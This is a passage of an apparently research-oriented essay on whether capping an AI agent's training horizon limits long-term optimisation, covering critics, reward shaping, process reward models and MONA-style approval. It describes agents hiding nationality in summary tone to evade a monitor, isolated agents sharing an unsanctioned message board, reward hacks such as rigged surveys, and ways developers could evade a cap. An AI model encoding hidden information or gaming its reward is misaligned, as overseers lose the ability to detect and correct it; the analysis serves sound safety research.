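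The coding company Cursor trains its model Composer with a simpler method. According to Cassano and Rush in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, it applies the final reward to every token in a chain of segments, which strengthens the summaries that led to success and weakens those that lost important information. In one example, Composer worked for 170 turns on getting the game Doom to run on an unusual system, and condensed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000. The summary lists unfinished work "for the next assistant" and records changes to the virtual machine that came with the task. Those changes stay in the files whether or not a summary mentions them, so a coding agent has a persistent environment as well as notes.

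| Method and test | Context per segment | Length of task | Baseline | Result with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO, calling functions to solve coding problems | 4,000 tokens | Up to 8 segments and 100 steps | 44.5%, trained with one 32,000-token context | 47.7% |
| SUPO, difficult searches | 64,000 tokens | Up to 3 segments and 100 steps | 39.0%, trained with one 64,000-token context | 53.0% |
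| MemAgent (14 billion parameters), questions about long documents | 8,000 tokens | Up to 3.5 million tokens | 2.3% at 896,000 tokens, same base model without the method | 75.8% at 896,000 tokens; 71.1% at 3.5 million |
| CompactionRL on GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 64,000 tokens | Up to 3 compactions and 250 turns | 50.5%, compaction without this training | 56.0% |
| CompactionRL on GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64,000 tokens | Same | 13.5%, compaction without this training | 20.2% |
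| CompactionRL on GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 80,000 tokens | Same | 59.8%, compaction without this training | 66.4% |
| CompactionRL on GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 80,000 tokens | Same | 21.3%, compaction without this training | 26.2% |
| Cursor's self-summarization, software engineering | 40,000 or 80,000 tokens before each summary | Hundreds of actions on hard tasks | A carefully tuned summarization prompt | Half the error from compaction |

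The most useful comparisons for the cap are between a chain of short segments and one long context. SUPO's chain of 4,000-token segments beat ordinary training with the same total length by 3.2 percentage points, but that is only about four problems out of 128, so the two roughly tied. Li and colleagues compared a chain of 80,000-token segments with training in a single 160,000-token context, and the chain scored higher on both benchmarks (66.4% to 64.0% and 26.2% to 23.2%). Dividing up the task therefore seems to lose little or none of the benefit of long-horizon training when the final reward reaches every segment.

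These tasks last hundreds of turns at most, which software can complete in hours. Chaining 30 real days in the shop would use the same calculation but produce only one reward a month, so the developer would need many shops or a simulator to collect enough rewards.

### Credit for writing the notes

A shared reward trains everything at once, which makes it hard to tell whether delayed credit improves the summaries themselves. Li and colleagues ran a variant of CompactionRL that still used summaries in training but left the summary tokens out of the update. With GLM-4.5-Air, the variant scored 64.5% on the software repairs, against 66.4% for the full method, and 21.7% on the command-line tasks, against 26.2%. The summaries grew longer and more detailed when the final reward trained them, and shorter when it did not. The comparison shows that later success shaped what the model wrote in its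 summaries, but it doesn't test separate daily scores, because the variant still gave the agent's other actions credit for the final result.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built a system much closer to the shop agent. In *Connect the Dots*, they wanted to train agents that keep improving during a long deployment. In one of their games, the agent uses four buttons to cross a grid full of holes, and each new environment assigns the buttons to different directions. The agent solves four tasks in a row in the same environment. Between tasks, a separate episode writes a hint that goes into the prompt for the next task. A good hint records what each button does.

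Writing the hint earns only a small reward of its own, for correct formatting. The rest of its credit comes from later tasks, because the algorithm scores each episode by the average reward of that episode and the future tasks. Task-solving episodes are scored the same way, so here they get long-range credit too. Averaging makes the credit smaller but doesn't change its sign. Over 30 days, the supplier note's +13.5 would become +0.45 per day, and training would still encourage it.

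During training, success on the first task, where the agent has no hint, rose from 18% to 45%, and success on the fourth rose from 28% to 76%. The gap between them thus grew from 10 percentage points to 31. Some of that growth may come from better use of the hints, which scoring each task separately would also train, so the full 21-point increase can't be attributed to rewarding the writer for later success.

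In early experiments on the same game, Chen and colleagues also tried a cruder form of credit, using the sum of the rewards for the whole sequence as one final reward, but they could not train the agent effectively that way. A shared monthly reward might likewise be too noisy to teach a shop agent much about a single note, even though it formally reaches back to day 1.

Other work stores memory outside the context. In *Memex(RL)* (2026), by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the agent archives tool outputs and other records in a database, keeps a short index in its context, and learns when to fetch the originals. The researchers note that a good index may help only many steps later, and they designed the training to preserve credit for decisions whose benefits are delayed. Capping the length of the context or the summary would therefore do little to limit what the agent can remember. *A Survey of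 Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats rewards that span episodes as a normal way to train a system to choose which memories to keep and which to revise.

Note-writing can also be trained in a way that depends less on distant results. Many later actions separate a summary from the final reward, so the reward is a weak signal of the summary's quality. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) therefore adds a second score, on the premise that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. After each compaction, the same model assigns probabilities to the agent's next tokens twice, once with the summary and once with the full history. A larger difference gives the summary a lower score. Compared with using the task reward alone, adding this signal improved results by 4.6 percentage points on a search benchmark and 4.3 on software repairs.

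The extra score does not depend on whether the task succeeds. A developer under a one-day cap could use it to train the shop agent's notes, for example by checking whether a copy of the agent that has read the note makes the same decisions the next morning as one that has the full record. RECAP also keeps the final task reward, so it would not satisfy a cap unmodified. If the model learned from monthly profits how to act on the full history, this score would train the notes to preserve that behaviour.

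### Giving up reward today

The supplier note lowers today's reward for the sake of later days. Two projects have trained language models in settings where a similar trade can increase total reward. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a model play the same game three times in a row. The game restarts each time, but the full transcript of earlier attempts stays in the context, so restarting evidently does not separate the episodes. The reward is the number of successes across all three attempts. The researchers explain that the model may "sacrifice immediate reward" early on to learn something useful for later attempts. After this training, a model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two games that it had not trained on.

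An experiment by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues comes closer to measuring the trade. Their method, LaMer, also gives a model three attempts, with a written reflection after each failure. It credits early actions with rewards from later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt, and trains each reflection on the reward from the next attempt. On Minesweeper, LaMer succeeded on the first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best ordinary training method. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 55.1%. On a simulated shopping website, LaMer also did worse on the first attempt (67.8% against 73.4%) and better within three (89.1% against 75.2%). It did not do worse on the first attempt in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the whole board is visible, so there is less to gain from exploring.

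Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model learned to use its first attempt to gather information. The result is consistent with that, but it does not show that the model fails on purpose. A success ends the sequence, and the discount reduces the reward for later successes, so the model could never gain by deliberately failing when it already knew how to win. Ordinary training may also do better on the first attempt simply because it concentrates on winning immediately.

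In the same project, keeping only the agent's written reflections worked better than keeping only the transcripts in all three environments, by 80.5% to 69.5% on Minesweeper and 56.4% to 34.8% on Sokoban. A rule that deleted the transcripts but let the agent keep its own notes would have left the more useful form of memory between episodes in place.

The discount also affects how strongly training encourages actions that help later episodes. At 0.6 per day, the supplier note's 29 savings would be worth only about 0.75 points in total, so the note would still lose 0.25 points overall and training would discourage it. At 0.9, the setting that worked best on Minesweeper, the same savings would be worth about 4.3 points and training would encourage the note.

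Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model will knowingly give up reward in one episode to leave a note that increases reward only in a later one. The supplier note example could serve as a simple test. Researchers would train one group of models with separate daily scores and another with a shared score, then compare how often each group gave up the 1 point to leave the note. A third group, with separate scores but a persistent shop, would show whether the environment alone is enough to produce this behavior.

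### When separate episodes are not separate

A developer could try to avoid the problem by denying each day's agent access to earlier notes. That only works if the agents are actually isolated from each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared an unsanctioned message board.

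A leak like this would carry information between days, but it would not by itself carry reward back to earlier days. If the developer scored each day separately, the shop agents would be in much the same position as agents with permitted notes. A leak does more damage when the developer relies on isolation to make a shared reward harmless. For example, a developer might reward each of 30 one-day agents with the group's average score, assuming that none can affect another's result. If the agents can leave each other messages, that average rewards the day-1 agent for the savings its note makes possible on the 29 later days.

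## Can a learned critic turn distant outcomes into short-term rewards?

Scoring each day separately keeps the month's result out of training only if each score depends solely on that day's results. The developer can add to the score an estimate of how well the shop will do from the next day onwards. This estimate comes from a learned critic, also called a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. If the critic learned from earlier months, those months' final results affect the score the agent receives at the end of each day.

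### Passing value back one day at a time

A critic can learn by waiting. The developer runs the shop for a month, adds up the reward that followed each day, and moves the critic's estimate for that day towards the total. *Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. It compares the estimate for today with today's reward plus the estimate for tomorrow:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate for the present situation s, r is the reward that arrives before the next situation s′, and γ is the discount factor. The *temporal-difference error* δ measures how much better or worse things look after a day than they did before it. The critic then corrects itself by a fraction α of the error:

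V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the same update when describing a recent critic for language agents. Training a critic partly on its own estimate for the next moment is called *bootstrapping*.

Suppose the shop earns no reward until day 30, when a good customer survey brings a reward of 100. Let γ be 0.99 per day and α be 1, and start every estimate at 0. In each pass, the developer updates each day's estimate once, in order from day 1 to day 30. The first pass changes only day 30's estimate, because every earlier day has no reward and is followed by a day whose estimate is still 0. On the second pass, day 29's estimate becomes 99, because day 30's estimate is now 100.

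| After pass | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 28 | Day 29 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 98.0 | 99 | 100 |
| 29 | 0 | 75.5 | 98.0 | 99 | 100 |
| 30 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 98.0 | 99 | 100 |

The value moves back one day per pass until day 1 is worth 100 × 0.99²⁹, or about 74.7. No update looks more than a day ahead. A smaller α would slow the process, and updating the days in reverse order would finish it in one pass. With γ = 1, day 1 would be worth the full 100. Jiang and colleagues describe that setting as typical for language models whose only reward comes from an automatic check at the end of the task.

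So far only the critic has changed. To train the agent, the developer uses δ as the score for an action. Suppose the good survey depends on a customer panel, which the agent can start only on day 1 and at a cost of 1 point. With a panel, day 2 is worth 75.5, and without one it is worth nothing. If the agent currently starts a panel half the time, day 1 is worth about 36.9 on average, and the scores are

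start a panel: δ = −1 + 0.99 × 75.5 − 36.9 ≈ +37

don't start one: δ = 0 + 0 − 36.9 ≈ −37

The developer can calculate both as soon as day 1 ends. Training then strongly encourages the panel 29 days before the survey that makes it useful.

Many systems mix estimates with rewards that actually arrived. A common way to do this, *generalized advantage estimation*, adds up the errors of the following steps with shrinking weights:

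A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The score relies on the critic's estimate for the next moment when λ is 0, and on the actual rewards all the way to the end when λ is 1. A developer under a one-day cap could cut off the sum of errors at the end of the day, but the last error would still include the critic's estimate for the next day.

### Results from other months

The sample cap forbids rewarding an action "for results that arrive more than one day later". Suppose the developer runs the shop through January, fits a critic to the records, and uses it to train the agent in February. On February 1 the agent starts a panel, and that evening, before February's survey has happened, the critic gives the action a high score. The score would be the same if the developer closed the shop on February 2, so no distant result of this action has affected it. The developer has complied with the wording of the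 cap, but the agent has still learned from January's surveys to start panels.

Adding dates to the rule does not help. A ban on scores that use data recorded more than a day after the action would still allow the critic's score, because every January record is older than every February action. The definition of the effective horizon covers this case because it also counts actions of the same kind. If January's panels had led to bad surveys, the critic would have given February's panel a lower score.

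Other ways of scoring a step are easier to cover with a narrowly worded rule. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CriticSearch, in which a frozen language model judges each search action after reading the completed attempt and the reference answer, so the score depends on what followed the action. The paper's own method, PROVER, is harder to classify. A judge picks a segment of an attempt, and the system runs new continuations in the environment to work out how much credit the segment deserves. These continuations are real results of the same kind of action, but they aren't what happened next in the original attempt, so a developer could argue that the rule does not mention them.

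### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted answer

An appendix to the MONA paper contains two theorems about how much long-term optimisation a critic can restore. Let V*(s) be the largest total reward that any policy can expect from situation s. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer whose approval for an action is the expected V* of the situation it leads to. According to Theorem B.3, myopic training with this approval produces an optimal long-term policy.

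The proof is short. The score for an action is

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] = Q*(s, a)

so the myopic agent picks the action with the highest Q*. The best total from s is the total after the best first action, which means that V*(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] for the action the agent picks. The same equation holds for V*(s′), and for the situation after that. Substituting each into the one before, until the episode ends, leaves V*(s) equal to the expected sum of the rewards that the myopic agent collects. No policy can do better.

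Theorem B.4 needs only an ordinary expert. Let π be the expert's policy and V_π(s) the total it can expect from s. If approval is γE[V_π(s′)], the trained policy μ earns at least as much as the expert from every situation. To see why, note that μ picks the action with the highest r(s, a) + γE[V_π(s′)]. The expert's own action was one of the options, so

V_π(s) ≤ r(s, μ(s)) + γE[V_π(s′)]

We can apply the same inequality to V_π(s′) and then to each later state's value until the end. This replaces the expert's expected totals with the rewards μ collects, so V_π(s) ≤ V_μ(s). Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement on the expert, compared with a "0-step" improvement from imitation.

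The developer can then fit a new critic to μ and train again. If the estimates are exact and the number of situations and actions is finite, each round improves the policy until no change of action helps, at which point the policy is optimal.

These results and Theorem 3.1 of the same paper are both correct, though they seem to conflict. The theorem states that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later situations. In the theorem's diagram, no arrow leads from a later situation to the approval for today's action. That is also true of a critic, whose score is final before tomorrow begins. But the diagram covers a single episode and leaves out where the approval function came from. If it came from V*, the actions that raise today's approval are exactly the ones that raise the month's reward, so the agent behaves as if it had an incentive over day 30, even though it has one only over today's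 score.

The two kinds of training can still reward different behavior. If customers stopped answering surveys in March, an agent trained on the month's actual results would start to lose reward for building panels that month, while an agent trained on the January critic would keep gaining reward for them until the developer refitted the critic.

This difference offers little reassurance about reward hacking, because V* includes any reward that the flawed reward function gives for a hack. In the camera experiment, the agent with a horizon of 1 did not block the camera, but its approval came from the value function of a policy that pushed in only one box. Theorem B.3 implies that the same agent would have blocked the camera if its approval had come from the optimal value function for the environment's actual reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval based on observed consequences.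 In another of their experiments, hacking returned when they scored actions by letting a frozen model finish the task.

Nor can an inspector tell a dangerous approval function from a safe one by its mathematical form. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, uses an identity that recovers a one-step reward from long-run values:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the policy takes next. The identity also works in reverse. If we replace Q with any table of immediate scores, including the ratings of a careful person who has never seen the accounts, the formula gives a reward for which those scores are the correct long-run values. Every approval function is therefore formally a critic for some reward, but it matters for the cap only if its scores depend on distant results.

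### Reward shaping

Developers have long had a reason to think that adding estimates of future value to a reward is harmless. *Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, and careless shaping changes what the agent learns. Klassen (2016) describes an example in lecture slides. An agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a goal and was not penalised for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

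Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to prevent this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They assign each situation a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding towards the goal now earns a bonus, and riding away brings an equal penalty. The optimal policies stay the same for any choice of Φ. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, the only other kind of change guaranteed to preserve them is multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

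The reason is that the additions cancel. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

γⁿΦ(final situation) − Φ(first situation)

The agent can't change the first situation, and the potential at the end of the task is zero. Klassen notes that choosing Φ = V* would make learning easy, because the best total shaped reward would then be zero from every situation. With this choice, the shaped reward is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), the temporal-difference error. Since V*(s) is the same for every action the agent could take in s, maximising this reward one step at a time gives the same policy as Theorem B.3.

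Under a one-day cap, the shaping rewards cancel within the day and add no incentive if the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of each day. If tomorrow morning keeps its potential, the day's total includes γⁿΦ(tomorrow), and so includes whatever information Φ contains about the rest of the month. A developer could truthfully cite a theorem that shaping does not change the optimal policy, but in this case the theorem would apply to the full month, while the training covers one day.

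The estimates can affect training without appearing in the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose stored action values start at the potentials makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. The result applies to algorithms that store a value for each action, and developers don't usually train language models this way. But where such algorithms are used, a record of every reward could miss long-range estimates contained in the learner's starting values.

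### Step scores made from final answers

Researchers often call a critic for language models a *process reward model*. The name is misleading under a cap that permits process rewards, because many of these models learn their step scores from final outcomes.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score the steps of mathematical solutions without paying people to mark them. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that step and compared the answers with the known one. A "soft" label is the share of these answers that are correct, while a "hard" label is 1 if any are correct and 0 otherwise. They trained the scoring model on hard labels because these fitted easily into ordinary language-model training.

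Math-Shepherd then rewarded a model at the end of each reasoning step. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set. Training with a learned score for the whole solution instead raised accuracy slightly less, to 81.8% and 31.3%. Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA's ban on observed consequences excludes.

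Later work applied the idea to agents. *AgentRM* (2025) organises an agent's attempts at a task into a search tree and uses it to distribute the final reward among the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes methods that reward a language model according to a learned prediction of future success. It notes that their main practical limit is that they need many attempts from the same situation. A robot can't easily return to an earlier moment to try again, and a real shop can't rerun the same day several times with the same customers.

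Temporal-difference learning avoids those repeated attempts. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trained a step-level critic for language agents in tasks where the only reward arrives at the end. The critic learns how promising each step is and how much progress that step makes over the previous one. The paper computed the critic's training targets from temporal-difference errors, blended with λ = 0.95, and compared them with labels made by finishing the task repeatedly from each step. The repeated attempts used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. Using the temporal-difference critic to choose among an agent's possible actions on WebShop gave a success rate of 76.0%, compared with 70.5% for the critic trained on repeated attempts.

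Most of these results come from using a critic to choose actions, without retraining the agent. Xi and colleagues also used their critic as the reward for reinforcement learning on two tasks, where it produced steadier improvement than the other reward models they tried.

Choudhury's experiment comes closest to showing the evasion. His method, which is separate but also called AgentPRM, repeats three stages. First, the current policy plays thousands of household tasks in ALFWorld, each up to 30 actions long. A critic then learns from these runs to predict how likely each action is to lead to success. Finally, the developer trains the policy on single turns, using the critic's score as the reward and a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. An inspector who looked only at the final stage would see one-turn episodes with no reward from later turns.

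A 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over successive rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model at the time, scored 76.1% with prompting alone. The method applies Theorem B.4, using a learned approximation instead of the exact value function. Choudhury's motive was convenience, since common software for training language models on human preferences handled only single turns, and his method needed just one additional component.

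Critics can also be small. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic that estimates future reward both before each of the agent's turns and before each token within the turn. The critic kept only two of the 28 layers of the language model it was built from. In the paper's comparisons, it gave better results than one with all 28 layers and cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0% of WebShop tasks.

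Their settings, with γ and λ both at 0.95 per turn, also show how much of the long-range signal can pass through a critic. A reward that arrives 30 turns after an action enters that action's score directly with a weight of (0.95 × 0.95)³⁰, or about 5%. With an accurate critic, the reward's total influence would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and the critic would supply the difference. An auditor who traced only actual rewards back to earlier actions would miss more than three-quarters of that influence. They were doing ordinary long-horizon training and did not try to respect a cap.

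Some critics receive information that the agent lacks. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Meta's SWEET-RL method introduced such a "privileged" critic for multi-turn language agents. If the critic in the shop received this month's final accounts, the daily score would depend on the distant results of the action being scored, and even the narrow wording of the cap would forbid that score.

### What weakens the route

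Theorem B.3 assumes a perfect critic, but real critics make mistakes. Choudhury trained a policy against a critic fitted to 10,000 runs. After about 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, eventually dropping from 82% to 70%, while the critic's scores kept rising because the policy had learned to exploit the critic's errors. He tried training several critics on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when this happened, but all their scores rose together. In another run, noise in the critic reduced a policy's success rate from 64% to 32% before it recovered.

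Errors like these reduce the pressure towards the real distant outcome, but they don't make training safe, because an action that scores well only because the critic is wrong is a single-step reward hack. Refitting the critic to the new policy's runs corrects many of the errors and so restores the long-term pressure.

A critic can also be quite inaccurate and still teach the long-term plan. Step rewards preserve the behaviour that is best for the final outcome if the best action has a strictly higher total step reward than any action that leads to a worse outcome (*Agentic In-Context Learning*, 2026). In the panel example, suppose that the critic's errors remove 5% of the value each time it moves back a day. Day 1's share of the survey reward drops from 74.7 to about 17, but the panel loses the agent only 1 point, so training still encourages the panel.

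An action that improves the month's outcome by half a point could be indistinguishable from noise, so this route is weaker for subtle long-term strategies than for ones with large benefits.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a wide range of other step rewards, including scores from a language-model judge and checks on intermediate values. None of them helped on either of the two datasets with any of the three model sizes tested. These designs did not use a critic fitted to later success, so their failure is weak evidence against that approach. It does show that dividing a task into steps and scoring each one doesn't reliably produce a useful training signal.

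The critic's estimates also depend on whose data it is trained on, because a critic fitted to one policy estimates what will happen if *that policy* continues. Suppose the first critic is trained on data from honest shopkeepers who always survey every customer. A panel of satisfied customers makes no difference to their results, so the critic gives it no value and the first round of training does not encourage the agent to build one. But if a panel happens to exist on day 28, the agent can learn to survey only the people on it, because doing so produces a better result within the day. The developer then fits a second critic to the new agent. In this agent's runs, an early panel does lead to a good survey result, so the second round rewards the agent for building one on day 2.

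The two-part hack thus takes two rounds to appear. A critic fitted once to the records of trusted people restores much less of the original pressure than one that the developer keeps refitting to the agent's own results. The critic fitted once can still teach the agent to outperform those people, as Theorem B.4 implies. Choudhury combined his usual critic, in equal parts, with one fitted to a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time. The trained policy succeeded 82% of the time, although the usual critic also contributed to that gain.

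The critic's estimates also become less reliable as a new policy moves away from the one that produced the critic's data, so Choudhury's method penalises that departure. The penalty limits how much the policy can change in each round, but each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the changes add up.

### A critic that stops at the cap

A short data window stops a critic from turning distant outcomes into short-term rewards if the value after the end of the window is set to zero. VETTA does this after the last step of each recorded attempt, which loses nothing important in its experiments because an attempt covers a whole task. If the shop's developer used the same rule on one-day recordings, no value could pass from one day to the day before. On the 30-day chain, day 30 would still be worth 100, but days 1 to 29 would be worth nothing, however many passes the critic made.

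Replacing that zero with the critic's estimate for tomorrow lets outcomes from the whole month influence training again. Programmers have a good reason to make this change, since the shop will still be in business the next day and zero is a poor prediction of its future value. Short recordings alone don't limit training to short-term outcomes. For example, CompactionRL, the method for training coding agents across summaries, gave every short segment credit for the final result.

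A critic that predicts only "the next 24 hours" could also reach too far. If the developer adds its prediction at closing time to the day's actual reward, the score covers two days. And if the critic learns by bootstrapping from the same 24-hour estimate for the following day, value again moves back through the month. The critic needs a deadline that does not move. Let V_h(s) be the reward expected in the h hours that remain before the cap's limit, and update it hour by hour:

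V_h(s) ← r + γV_{h−1}(s′), with V₀ = 0

(The arrow stands for a full correction, with α = 1.) Each update trains an estimate on one that is an hour closer to the deadline, and the chain ends at zero. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses the same function V on both sides, so its chain ends only when the task ends.

A critic of this kind does not evade the cap, because it learns only from rewards that the developer was already allowed to use. If the survey on day 30 had gone differently, none of the critic's estimates for day 1 would change. The critic can still make training more efficient, for example by crediting a morning price cut with the afternoon sales it usually brings, before those sales happen. But it cannot make switching to the better supplier on day 3 look worthwhile, because with the deadline in place the switch is a $200 loss again.

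## Can an overseer's approval carry hidden information about outcomes?

A learned critic is fitted to records that an auditor can ask to see. It is harder to trace what went into an overseer's ratings of the agent's actions, whether the overseer is a manager, a committee or another AI model. MONA depends on such ratings, and a one-day cap that permits approval as a reward needs MONA's rule that the overseer must not observe what an action led to. Without that rule, a developer could wait for the month's profit, ask a manager to turn it into daily ratings, and call those ratings approval.

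### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The later ones rely more on outcomes, which should raise the agent's reward but also makes the agent more likely to find strategies that nobody understands.

In the first method, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself after the agent's action, and approves the action to the extent that it would help her. The shop agent starts a customer panel on day 2 to rig the survey on day 28. A manager who would survey every customer has no use for that panel, so she gives it no approval. This method is very restrictive because she also gives no approval to good strategies that she couldn't carry out.

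In the second method, she predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. People can often judge a plan that they could not have devised, so the agent has more room to outperform her. She might give the panel a few points because it could help test new products. The rigged survey adds nothing to the panel's score because she hasn't thought of it. The researchers expect this method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main comparisons.

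These two methods involve only imagined outcomes. But a manager who reads the accounts every month and notices that months with a panel end in good surveys may start to rate panels highly without working out why. The list misses this way of extending the effective horizon because it ranks methods by what the overseer consults about the present action.

In the third construction, the manager delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. The agent can then earn approval for plans that only the forecaster understands, and the manager has to trust that the forecaster cares about the same things she does.

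In the fourth, the overseer finishes the task herself, either in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and bases her approval on the reward she gets. This rules out hacks that she would almost never complete, but not hacks that she might complete by mistake. If the agent has named its panel "customers for survey", the manager may reach simulated day 28, see a list with that name and send the survey to it, completing the hack without knowing that there is one. If she scores 95 instead of the 70 she would have got from all the customers, the agent gets 25 more points of approval for the panel.

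In the fifth, the agent finishes the task in the simulator. It can send the survey to the panel itself, so it doesn't need to nudge anyone. The sixth waits for the real final reward and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning, which removes MONA's benefit entirely.

The wording of the sample cap clearly covers the sixth construction, and also the fourth if the manager runs the real shop for a month. With a fast simulator, the developer could have all the other scores ready by the evening of day 2.

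### The loan applications

The clearest evidence that the construction matters comes from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised invented loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected each loan using only its own summary. A second copy of the model, which training did not change, penalised any mention or hint of nationality in the summaries.

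The researchers rigged the data so that cheating would pay. They labelled each application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if not, flipped a random 30% of the labels, and then assigned nationalities to match the final labels. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

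0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while an agent that used nationality could reach 1.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also trained the summary. The agent's performance rose above 0.4, although the monitor almost never caught the agent mentioning nationality. Under MONA, the summary step received only the monitor's score, and the agent's performance levelled off at about 0.4.

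To find out how the ordinary agent was doing it, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the correct answer the same. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change, so nationality was causing the ordinary agent's decisions. The ordinary agent had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, which meant "accept", the agent praised her low ratio of debt to income and her stable profession. When it listed her as English, which meant "reject", the agent warned about her thin margin and suggested checking her employment history.

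The researchers then changed the source of the approval. They still trained the summary step on its own, but gave each summary to a frozen model that decided on the loan, and rewarded the summary according to that decision. This closely resembles the fourth construction, with the frozen model in the overseer's place. The hack returned, with the agent again putting nationality into the tone and the frozen model responding to it. The swap test again showed that nationality was driving the decisions. When a language model rated the summaries without seeing any decision, the hack did not appear.

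This code worked even with a frozen partner, which can't learn a secret code together with the agent. The reader didn't need to learn anything, because a doubtful summary makes almost any reader more likely to refuse a loan. Another test supports this explanation. Early in ordinary training, a frozen model that read the agent's summaries did nearly as well as the agent itself. Later in training, the agent gained a large advantage from making the decision itself, which suggests that it first exploited habits the frozen model already had and then developed a more private code.

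The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment either. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so tone was easier to learn.

The researchers built the temptation into the data, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would do this elsewhere. But it does show that scoring one step at a time offers little protection when each step is scored by letting someone else complete the task.

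### How a prediction market lets outcomes in

Approval based on a prediction market can carry hidden information about outcomes even though, unlike in a replay, nobody runs the task to its end before giving the score. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. In the loan task, a contract might pay $1 if the final decision matches the label. After a neutral summary, the contract should trade at about 70 cents. If a trader notices that the agent writes warmly about some nationalities and coldly about others, she will pay up to $1 because she expects the decision to be right. The overseer, who sees only the price, converts it into an approval of 1.0 instead of 0.4, and training rewards the coded summary.

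Nobody in this example acted dishonestly. The overseer asked for the best available forecast, and the trader had no reason to mention the code because the market paid her for predicting the reward correctly. Farquhar and colleagues give this example as a warning, although elsewhere in the paper they list prediction markets among the ways to produce careful approval. They have since taken the stricter position that the overseer must not consult a highly accurate predictor and then simply rate the predicted outcome.

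In the shop, a market on the day-28 survey would already have a price on day 2, well within the one-day cap. Real results still shape that price in two ways. Traders expect to be paid according to the actual survey, so they look for anything that will affect it, including the panel. Traders who forecast earlier surveys well also have more money to bet, so they influence the price more. If panels had led to bad surveys in the past, the price would fall when the agent started a panel. The manager could reduce this leak of information about outcomes by reading the traders' reasons and approving only what she understands and wants, but she would then be making her own prediction again, with better advice.

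### Should raters see what happened next?

There is also a good argument for showing overseers more about outcomes. A rater who has to guess the future can be misled, and the agent supplies much of the information the rater uses to guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared raters who judged a conversation as soon as it ended with raters who first saw a simulation of its consequences.

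In their main setting, a chatbot acted as a shopping assistant. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the three products on offer only by asking the chatbot. The researchers measured the customer's true benefit as −1 for buying something without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the result of the purchase and rated the service.

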